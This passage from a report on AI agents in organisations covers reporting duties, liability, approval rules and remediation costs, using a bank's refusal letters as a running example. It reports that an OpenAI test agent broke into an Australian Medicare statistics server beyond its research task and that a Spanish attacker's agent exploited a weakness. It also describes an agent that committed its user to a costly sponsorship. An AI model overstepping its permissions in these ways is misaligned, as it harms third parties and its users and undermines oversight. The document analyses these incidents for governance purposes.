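Sample review shortens the last term. If an employee reads one refusal in twenty, the sample will include two or three of the 50 wrong letters every day, and an employee who checks the fee schedule should notice the pattern within a week. If the fault affects only one refusal in 500, the agent sends a wrong letter every other day, and the sample will include one about every 40 days. By then, the agent will have sent about 20 wrong letters, far fewer than 10,000. A fault has to be fairly common to reach many customers quickly, and sampling finds common faults soonest.

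This suggests that the right check depends on the reporting duty. If an error becomes reportable only in large numbers, reviewing a sample may be enough, as long as the employee can recognise the error and stop the agent. If a single error is reportable, as with some misaddressed letters, sampling will usually find it too late. Only a check before sending, by a person or by software that compares the address with the account, can prevent the breach.

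### Outputs that are themselves disclosures

An error in an earnings script, an annual report or a breach notice needs less tracing because the AI output is itself the disclosure. If the error is material, the organisation misinforms investors or a regulator as soon as it publishes or files the document, and it usually has to issue a correction.

A legal article on Mondaq describes a listed company that used an AI tool to draft its chief executive's answers to likely questions on an earnings call. Nobody checked the answers thoroughly, and one misstated the company's compliance with SEC disclosure requirements. After analysts and regulators spotted the error, the company faced an inquiry and its share price fell. The article doesn't name the company, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

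US law already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They do not have to certify an earnings-call script, even though investors may trade on it within seconds. An approval rule therefore adds more protection for the script than for the annual report, which executives already have a strong reason to check.

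An accurate disclosure can also cause trouble. Suppose a company's agent answers a shareholder's email and includes unpublished sales figures. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that unintentionally gives material information to certain investors must publish it promptly, which generally means within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure or before the next day's trading starts, whichever is later. Whether an agent's email counts as the company's own disclosure may be open to argument, but a company would not want to litigate the question.

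Documents about the same event must also agree with each other. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while its reporting obligations required it to describe what had actually happened. When investors sued, the court compared the regulatory record with the public statements and let key claims proceed. As far as the case shows, no language model wrote those statements. But the same mismatch could easily appear if a company had one AI agent draft a report to a regulator and another draft the press release, so a person who approves either document should have both.

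Some of the bank's ordinary letters also belong in this group. When a US bank investigates a disputed debit payment and finds no error, Regulation E requires it to explain its findings in writing and tell the customer about their right to request the documents it relied on. If an agent reaches the correct conclusion but doesn't mention that right, the notice is legally defective. Preset wording would prevent this error more cheaply than having an employee check every letter.

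### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

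The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* lists aggregate statistics and internal file names among the non-public material.

The delay drew as much criticism as the breach:

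| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, rates the impact "low" and takes the portal offline |
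| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |

OpenAI thus waited at least 29 days after documenting the incident. A 72-hour rule like the GDPR's would have required it to report by mid-August, but it is not clear that any law set a deadline. The agent apparently opened no personal data, so the usual duty to report a data breach would not have applied, and a briefing to the responsible minister stated that the incident had no regulatory implications. The government has since considered mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI would welcome it.

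American laws for developers of the most advanced models would probably not have required a report either. Pao and colleagues report that California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of such an incident largely concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion into a statistics portal is unlikely to meet it. In a statement about another incident, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. A company that asked only whether the agent's actions had to be disclosed could have answered "no" and still ended up apologising to a parliament.

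Prior approval might have stopped the breach, but only if it had been required when the agent stopped requesting statistics and began sending the server instructions to carry out. A rule that an agent needs approval before it runs commands or creates files on someone else's computer would have covered that step. A person asked to approve research into medical spending would have had no reason to refuse, and nobody could have approved every web request, since OpenAI's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

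Such a rule works only if software detects the action. The instructions were sent through the same public interface as ordinary queries, so a filter might have missed them, and a reviewer without security training might have approved them. Blocking an action is better than requiring approval when there is never a good reason to approve it. For a test like this one, OpenAI could have avoided the problem more reliably by giving the agent saved copies of websites or blocking the means of attack.

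Requiring approval for the agent's actions would not have prevented the late notice, because people caused that delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted more of the facts before contacting those affected, and that it had learned to inform them "even with partial information". The GDPR already allows this by letting an organisation report in stages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* lists the company's new measures as immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates, a review of tests back to November 2025 and more monitoring during training. An organisation that gives agents access to the internet needs a similar plan, including the name of the person who sends the notice and a better address for reaching those affected than a public inbox.

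### The Spanish breach notice

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first report of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The affected organisation had reported it. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the agent logged into a system, searched for weaknesses on its own, found one, and used it to change personal data and view invoices. The AEPD did not name the organisation or the model, and was still reviewing the account.

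This agent did not belong to the organisation it attacked. Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) reports that a person chose the target and launched the agent, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* infers that an attacker used it as a tool. The affected organisation still had to consider whether it had to report the incident, because the duty under Article 33 depends on what happened to the data, regardless of who controlled the software.

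An approval rule for the organisation's own AI would have been irrelevant, since the organisation had no AI action to approve. If the attacker had been asked to approve the agent's actions, they would presumably have done so. Requiring an employee to confirm changes to important personal data, such as a customer's bank details, might have limited the damage, because the employee might have questioned the agent's changes. But this would not have stopped the agent from viewing invoices, and an agent exploiting a software flaw might have bypassed the confirmation step. The authority's deputy head, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España*, called human supervision essential but said it needs detection and containment fast enough to support it.

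The case is still useful for an organisation's list of its own errors, because changing personal data can be a breach, just as leaking it can. The bank's agent could cause a similar event without an attacker if it overwrote one customer's details with another's. Such breaches seldom appear in reports. Of the 518 notices the AEPD (2026) recorded in June 2026, 418 involved confidentiality and only 20 involved the integrity of data. Leaks may be more common, but altered records are also harder to notice, because the organisation still has a record and it may look normal.

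### The incentive not to look

Critics could object that tying approval to reporting duties rewards an organisation for not looking for errors. Most reporting deadlines begin when the organisation becomes aware of an event or reaches a conclusion about it. A bank that rarely checks its letters will seldom become aware of errors in them. If it judges the need for approval by how many errors it has reported, it will conclude that its agent is safe and check even less.

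The Medicare case gives this objection some support. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching its records, and Kwon agreed that it might otherwise have gone undiscovered. The search led to a public apology, a parliamentary hearing and calls for the company to be prosecuted.

Spanish figures suggest that reporting a data breach seldom leads to enforcement proceedings. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) received more than 2,700 breach notices in 2025, and its *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) stresses that notifying does not necessarily lead to proceedings. *Cyber monday flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm ECIJA, reports that proceedings over data breaches rose by 157 per cent that year, to 77 cases, and accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the value of all the authority's fines. The 77 cases equal less than 3 per cent of the notices, but this is only a rough guide to the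 risk of reporting, because some cases may have started with complaints or with notices from earlier years.

The main reply to this objection is that the approval rule starts by assuming that the output is wrong. Whether a misaddressed letter would be reportable depends on the letter and the law, not on how many such letters the bank has found, so a bank cannot weaken the approval requirement by refusing to look for errors. The objection is much stronger against a rule based on past reports, which is a good reason not to use one.

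The law also limits ignorance as an excuse for not reporting. Under HIPAA, the 60 days start when the organisation would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, and FINRA's 30 days can start when a firm should have reached a conclusion. Company directors in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, must try in good faith to set up and monitor a system for reporting problems. According to the article on Mondaq, courts hold directors liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, so this duty deters wilful blindness better than ordinary neglect.

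Some incentive remains, because the error rate also affects whether approval is worthwhile, and an organisation learns that rate only by looking for errors. The bank can reduce the problem by having people who don't answer to the team that runs the agent review samples of every type of action exempted from approval. A department could then skip approving each letter in advance, but someone would still have to check a sample of the letters for errors.

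## Could the error lead to a lawsuit or a penalty?

A bank that wrongly refuses a $35 refund usually has nothing to report, but it still owes the customer $35 and may owe more. Most of the law that determines the amount is older than AI. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so a customer has to sue a business that supplied or used it. AB 316, a California law discussed in JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that the error did not cause the loss.

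### A test in four parts

For each plausible error, the bank's lawyers can work through four questions:

1. Who could rely on the output?
2. What loss could follow?
3. Which legal theory fits?
4. Could many people sue together?

The customer drops the dispute because of a refusal letter and loses the refund. If the customer also misses a deadline because of the letter, they may lose the legal right to an investigation. A draft that nobody reads or sends causes neither loss.

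The answer to the third question affects what the customer has to prove. The table gives the usual requirements in simplified form.

| Legal theory | What the claimant generally has to show | How the bank's agent could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The business carelessly gave false information, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money | The agent writes that the bank never refunds a certain fee, so the customer lets a deadline pass |
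| Breach of contract | The business broke a promise | The agent refuses a refund that the account agreement promises |
| Negligence | The business failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | The agent pays the wrong person after an update that nobody tested |
| Discrimination | The business treated someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or age or, under some laws, used a practice that unjustifiably disadvantages such a group | The agent refuses more disputes from customers who write imperfect English |
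| Consumer protection | The business acted unfairly or deceptively | The agent tells customers that they can't appeal when they can |

Ordinary negligence is often a weak basis for suing over a wrong refusal, because US courts tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. Regulators can bring consumer protection cases even if no customer sues. The agent can also create a debt by offering a customer too much. Dickinson Wright explains that the electronic transactions law in nearly every US state allows software to form a binding contract that no person has reviewed.

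A statute can make the penalty larger than the loss. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, a customer who wins an individual case over a mishandled debit payment can recover the actual loss, an additional $100 to $1,000, and legal fees. An error on a $35 payment could cost the bank many times that amount.

Few lawyers would take a $35 case, but 10,000 customers with the same complaint have lost $350,000 between them. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if their claims raise common questions. A misread fee schedule is a good candidate because it caused every wrong letter in the same way. Many US banks' contracts require customers to bring claims one by one in private arbitration, and courts usually enforce these clauses. However, a customer's agreement to arbitrate doesn't stop a regulator from suing. This estimate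 doesn't include customers who never sue.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a wrong chatbot answer concerned a few hundred dollars. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did this, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

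Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal answered that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

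In 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind any court. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so a company that could show careful testing might do better on the question of reasonable care. Dickinson Wright still expects US courts to reach the same result, and the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Canada.

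An airline that made customers wait for an employee to approve each chatbot answer would lose most of the chatbot's benefit. It could instead have the software answer refund questions with the exact text of the policy. The bank can delay its refusal letter by a few hours, so human approval is at least practical there.

### Mobley v. Workday and claims by large groups

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that makes recommendations about a very large number of people. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

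Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' "agent" under discrimination law, meaning a party that acts on their behalf, because they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, but the court did not consider the group's potential size a reason to refuse.

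Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and a court can still break up a collective action after looking at the evidence. But the May 2025 ruling makes the fourth question more important. Applicants to different employers would normally struggle to show they had suffered the same wrong, but a shared screening system gave these applicants something in common. Patients make a similar argument in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action over denied care.

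Having a person approve each decision is weak protection against this kind of claim. A manager who reads one rejected application may find nothing wrong with the rejection, even if the software rejects older applicants at twice the rate of equally qualified younger ones. The difference appears only when someone compares results across many applicants. An employer worried about discrimination needs statistical tests of the system's decisions, whether or not a person also approves each one.

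### Invented citations in court filings

Courts have penalised lawyers for AI errors in documents the lawyers had approved. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Yao (2026) stresses in *Acting with AI* that the lawyers kept defending the cases after others questioned whether they existed. The court fined them $5,000. An American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, so the signature is a form of human approval, and lawyers can be penalised for signing without that inquiry.

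By the end of 2025, a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred cases worldwide in which a court found or strongly suspected that AI had invented material. The count includes people who represented themselves and cases where the court only issued a warning, so it doesn't show how many lawyers were penalised. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

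Large firms have made the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues on the case at K&L Gates, a large international firm. They put the material into a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The special master, whom the court had appointed to manage part of the dispute, was inclined to believe the brief until he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

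The four questions are easy to answer for a court filing. The judge and the opposing side rely on it, the client may lose the argument, and the court can penalise the lawyer directly without anyone proving a financial loss. That is a strong reason to require approval. In *Lacey*, several people handled the brief but nobody opened the cited cases, so approval has to include checking the citations. A law firm's rule should name the person who looks up each one in a legal database.

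### The Hand formula

Negligence law has its own way of deciding when a business should have checked. American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, named after Learned Hand, the judge who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A business is careless if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden (cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

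Suppose checking a refusal letter takes an employee five minutes, which costs the bank $3. One letter in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong letter costs the customer $35. Then B is $3, and P × L is 0.01 × $35, or 35 cents. On these figures, the bank is not careless if it sends the letters unread. The benefit of checking is actually less than 35 cents, because an employee will miss some of the wrong letters.

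The answer changes if the bank learns that the agent has misread the fee schedule and that one letter in five is wrong. P × L is then 0.2 × $35, or $7, so the bank should check the letters or stop sending them. The answer also depends on which precaution the court considers. If software can compare each letter with the current fee schedule for two cents, the bank may be careless for not using it even when only one letter in a hundred is wrong.

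The L in the formula is the loss to anyone, including customers who will never complain, while exposure covers only what the organisation would pay. The law can therefore require a check that costs the bank more than it saves it, and an approval rule based entirely on exposure could leave that check out.

Htin, a privacy and AI governance lawyer, applies the formula to human oversight in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Htin argues that each term is hard to estimate when the precaution is a person watching an AI system. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours in patterns that doctors cannot see, no amount of a doctor's time would verify the result, so B is effectively infinite. Courts may then infer in hindsight that somebody must have been careless because an accident happened.

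Htin proposes replacing the vague burden of "oversight" with specific duties. The organisation that uses the system would have to train reviewers on the system's failures and design their task around what people can do, for instance by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk management standard. Both the developer and the organisation using the system would monitor it after release and report failures, which would provide better estimates of P.

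These are proposals, and Htin does not put numbers into the formula. The difficulty with B is also much smaller for the bank's letter than for the tumour scan, because an employee can check a fee against a schedule. When a check takes a person a few minutes, a court can weigh its cost against the loss in the ordinary way.

### The proposed "reasonable agent" standard

Yao of Stanford University proposes a standard of care for the developers of AI agents. Under this "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent would have to describe what it plans to do and get confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. It would also have to show how uncertain its recommendations are and where they come from, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

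Yao gives the example of a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. If the product had no spending cap and no confirmation step for contracts, Yao would place liability on the company that built or supplied it. If the man had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments, he would share the blame.

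Some coding agents already ask permission before they run commands or use the network. Yao points out that these prompts concern technical risks, and that an agent may pass all of them and then sign a contract or publish an accusation. The proposed standard would instead require confirmation at the point where the legal consequences begin, much as the three questions do.

Its list of actions is so broad, though, that a literal reading would require the bank to confirm appointment reminders, because every letter to a customer affects a third party. Yao allows an informed user to relax the controls for specific kinds of action, and the bank could use the three questions to decide which kinds. No court has adopted the standard, and Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and accept them without thinking.

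### Whether a reviewer adds liability

Human approval can also make the organisation's legal position worse. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) covers a talk by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and of health policy at Stanford. She said tools with people in the loop may be more likely to create liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a claimant can connect the error to how the person used the tool. She also expected an opaque tool that performs poorly to attract fewer lawsuits than a better tool that is easy to understand, since lawyers would struggle to prove the opaque tool caused the harm.

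The reviewer may become a defendant too. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. Htin uses the case to illustrate the "liability sponge", a person who mainly absorbs blame for a system that nobody could have supervised well. Courts also expect doctors and lawyers to question advice before following it, and may find them at fault if they accept an obviously bad recommendation.

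Approval also leaves a record. If the bank's log records an employee accepting 250 refusals in 20 minutes, a customer's lawyer can use it to show that the bank knew the letters needed checking and did not check them. A bank that never required approval would have no such log, and could argue from the Hand formula that reading every letter was not worth the cost. This legal risk is a serious objection to nominal approval, especially in medicine, where patients often sue doctors by name.

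It is weaker for the bank. An employee who approves a $35 refusal is unlikely to be sued, and the bank would be liable for the letter whether or not a person approved it. The expected number of successful claims depends on both how many wrong letters go out and the chance that each leads to one. Suppose that 100 letters are wrong and that, without approval, 5 per cent of them would lead to a successful claim, so the bank would expect five. If reviewers stop 60 of the letters but the approval record doubles the chance of a successful claim to 10 per cent, the bank expects four. If they stop only 30, it expects seven, which is more than it would without review. These figures are invented, and no published count of lawsuits shows whether, or by how much, approval raises the chance of a claim.

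Mello recommended that hospitals monitor the riskiest tools most intensively and keep careful records of which version of a tool they used. She did not conclude that they should remove people from decisions. In practice, an organisation applying the approval rule should require approval for fewer actions if it can't give reviewers enough time to do the work.

### A model of who should pay

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare making the AI's user pay for harm with making the developer pay. In the model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The AI advises on whether the risky action will cause harm. If the AI is hallucinating, its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that detects some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

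A numerical example shows how the check depends on liability. Suppose the risky action earns the expert $100 but does $1,000 of harm in one case in five, and a $10 check detects 80 per cent of hallucinations. The expert cares only about money. Applied to these figures, the model's formulas give the following results when the AI advises that the risky action is safe:

| How often the AI's advice is free of hallucination | If the expert pays for harm | If the developer pays for harm |
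|---|---|---|
| Less than about 17 per cent of the time | Takes the safe action | Takes the risky action without checking |
| About 17 to 81 per cent | Checks first | Takes the risky action without checking |
| More than about 81 per cent | Takes the risky action without checking | Takes the risky action without checking |

An expert who has to pay for errors makes sensible use of whatever AI is available, but the developer then has no financial reason to improve it. This follows from De Chiara and colleagues' assumption that customers can't observe the AI's accuracy and so won't pay more for a better system. They find that making the user liable is the better rule only when it is important to get users to check the AI's output. Once the AI is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, the developer should pay.

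In the model, a liable developer has less reason to prevent hallucinations when users become better at catching them, because fewer lead to harm. Concern for reputation can also make an expert check too much or avoid a useful AI system, even when the developer would pay the damages.

The assumption about accuracy is too strong for a large bank, which can test an agent on old disputes and switch suppliers. The model also assumes that every victim is compensated, but most people wrongly refused $35 will receive nothing unless the bank finds the error itself. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that liability alone will lead to careful review, because a bank that pays for every error may reasonably decline to check outputs that are almost always right.

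### Vendor contracts

Meta's terms for businesses, which took effect on 30 October 2026, leave businesses responsible for the AI's mistakes. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, businesses must also indemnify Meta for losses and legal fees from claims arising from their use of its business agents. If an agent misstated a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop might have to answer the customer's claim and pay for Meta's defence as well. Whether a court would enforce the indemnity depends on the claim and the governing law.

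Reworked, a trade publication about workplace technology, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims any guarantee of accuracy, and that they typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Under such a cap, a bank that paid $100,000 a year for its agent could recover at most $100,000, even if wrong letters had cost it $350,000. The bank would first have to show that the provider had broken the contract. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that this is difficult under UK contracts too, because a supplier's duty to use reasonable care and skill does not guarantee that the agent's output is correct.

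Buyers with bargaining power can ask developers to accept more liability. Mello advised hospitals to use their licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurance is also less dependable than it was. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The forms are optional for insurers, so a business has to read its own policy.

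General liability policies seldom pay for a wrongly refused refund, because the customer's loss is purely financial. Professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's services, matter more to the bank. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Human approval would probably not restore cover under such wording, because the company would still have used AI to write the letter.

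Other insurers see a market for AI coverage. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, which introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Htin expects insurers to encourage precautions by charging less to companies that take them. The discount will work only if it exceeds the cost of the precaution, and insurers need data on AI errors to set it accurately.

### Bills in Congress

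Several proposals in the US Congress would move some of the loss back to developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate sections on the liability of developers and of the businesses that deploy their systems. It also has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could affect vendor contracts. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

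The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, is narrower. It would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) links to technical standards for verifying an agent's identity and the user's consent.

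The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires intent, but a company whose agent breaks into a server may not have intended the break-in or even known about it. The Hawley–Murphy bill responds to this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

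The bill would not change the bank's liability for a wrong refusal letter, because sending a letter is not hacking. The bill would matter if the same agent could run commands or log in to other companies' systems.

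## What would it cost to put the error right?

Most customers who receive a wrong refusal letter will never sue, but the bank still owes them refunds. The cost of correcting the letters depends on what the bank can reverse. An organisation may be unable to technically reverse an action, reverse its effects on people, or find the people affected. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

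### Three kinds of reversibility

A sent email is technically irreversible, because the sender can't remove it from the recipient's inbox, but its effects may be easy to reverse. If the bank emails a wrong refusal on Monday and sends an apology and $35 on Tuesday, most customers will have lost nothing.

A health insurer can reverse a wrong refusal of treatment in its records within seconds, but if the patient's illness has worsened in the meantime, late treatment may not restore their health. The insurer can then only offer money, and it will struggle to estimate the amount in advance.

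Mistakes are harder to correct when a chatbot keeps no logs. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers for six weeks that they have 30 days to dispute a card charge, when they have 60. The bank could easily correct the mistake if it knew whom the chatbot had told. Without logs, it has to write to every customer who might have asked, or wait for complaints from people who may not know that anything went wrong.

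| Error | Can anyone reverse the action technically? | Can anyone reverse the effects on people? | Can the organisation find those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank emails a wrong refusal | No | Usually, with a refund and interest | Yes, from its copies of the letters |
| The bank pays a refund into the wrong account | Usually, if the money is still there | Usually | Yes, from the payment records |
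| An insurer wrongly refuses a treatment | Yes | Not if the patient's health has suffered | Yes, from the claims records |
| A chatbot without logs gives a wrong deadline | No | Sometimes, if the bank can extend the deadline | No |
| An agent deletes documents that customers uploaded | Only if a backup exists | Usually, if the customers kept copies | Only if a list of the files survives |

Records also matter for legal reasons. According to the Mondaq article on chatbots, a wrong answer may oblige an organisation to investigate, find out whether it affected other users, and preserve the evidence. A useful log would include the customer's identity, the question, the answer and the information the chatbot used. If the bank knows which fee schedule the agent used for each letter, it can quickly find the letters that relied on the wrong one.

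### Estimating the cost

For errors that an AI system repeats, the earlier formula for letters affected (actions a day × error rate × days until detection) also gives the number of people affected. The cost is then roughly:

cost = look-back on every action in the period + people affected × (payment + handling)

The look-back covers every action because the organisation doesn't yet know which ones were wrong. "Detection" here means the day by which someone has noticed the fault and stopped the agent. If an employee notices but the agent keeps sending letters for another week, the look-back covers that week too.

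Suppose the bank's agent now handles more accounts and sends 500 refusal letters a day, of which 4 per cent are wrong. Rechecking an old letter costs $6, twice the $3 assumed earlier for checking a new one, because the employee has to reconstruct the account and the fee schedule as they stood when the letter was sent. Each wrong letter then costs $155 to correct: a $35 refund, $20 in interest and goodwill, and $100 for staff to recalculate the account, write to the customer and deal with any replies. All these figures are invented.

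| | Found after 45 days | Found after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to recheck | 22,500 | 2,500 |
| Look-back at $6 a letter | $135,000 | $15,000 |
| Customers with a wrong letter | 900 | 100 |
| Correction at $155 a customer | $139,500 | $15,500 |
| Total | $274,500 | $30,500 |
| Cost per wrong letter | $305 | $305 |

Finding the wrong letters costs about as much as correcting them. With 4 per cent wrong, an employee has to recheck 25 letters to find each one, which adds $150 to the $155 cost of correcting it. Refunds make up only $31,500 of the $274,500 total, so an estimate based on them alone would be far too low.

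The cost per wrong letter also depends on how common the errors are:

cost per wrong letter = cost of rechecking one letter ÷ error rate + payment + handling

If one letter in five is wrong, each wrong letter costs $185 to put right. If one in a hundred is wrong, each costs $755, because the bank has to check many more good letters to find it. The total cost of remediation therefore falls more slowly than the agent's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 4 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the 45-day total by only 38 per cent, to about $170,000.

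The total rises in proportion to the time to detection, so it is nine times as high after 45 days as after five. Reviewing a sample of one letter in twenty would cost $75 a day at $3 a letter, and even an employee who recognises only half of the errors would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one within five days. For faster systems, the bank should measure the time to detection in minutes, because the losses at the brokerage firm Knight Capital, described in the section on banks and securities firms, built up in less than an hour.

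The bank can also shrink the look-back if it can show that the fault affected only late fees. If these account for a fifth of the letters, it has to recheck 4,500 letters instead of 22,500, at a cost of $27,000. For very small refunds, it may be cheaper to pay every customer than to find the ones it owes. If each refund were $5, paying all 22,500 customers would cost $112,500 plus processing, which is less than the bank would spend searching for the 900 it owed.

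The $305 is an average. Once the bank has decided to recheck every letter, one more wrong letter adds only $155 to the cost. The estimate also leaves out legal claims, penalties and lost business, and it assumes that money can fully undo the harm to the customer.

### What a real look-back costs

Britain's car finance scheme provides better figures for checking the $6 and the $100. Between 2007 and 2024, many lenders failed to tell borrowers properly about their commission arrangements with car dealers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the lenders, designed a scheme to find and compensate the borrowers. The case isn't about AI, but it raises the same problem of searching many old decisions for the unfair ones.

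In a survey reported in the technical annex to the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme*, lenders expected screening one loan agreement to take a median of 4 minutes and a mean of 11. The median hourly cost of staff was £24, so 11 minutes costs £4.40, or a little under $6 at $1.30 to the pound. The median time to handle a case after screening was 52.5 minutes and the median hourly cost was £22, which comes to about £19 per case.

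Although $100 for handling looks high by that measure, the FCA's estimates work out to about £104 for each case that it expects to reach a full assessment. It estimates total administrative costs of £1.1 billion, including one-off investments and the screening of all 32.9 million agreements, and expects 10.6 million cases to reach that stage. Some borrowers will also take their disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which charges the lender £650 a case and has proposed raising that to £680.

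Before the survey, the FCA assumed screening would take about an hour, 15 times the median lenders later reported. Lenders' answers ranged from zero, where software did the screening, to 75 minutes. A bank could avoid a similar mistake by timing an employee on a hundred old letters before relying on an estimate.

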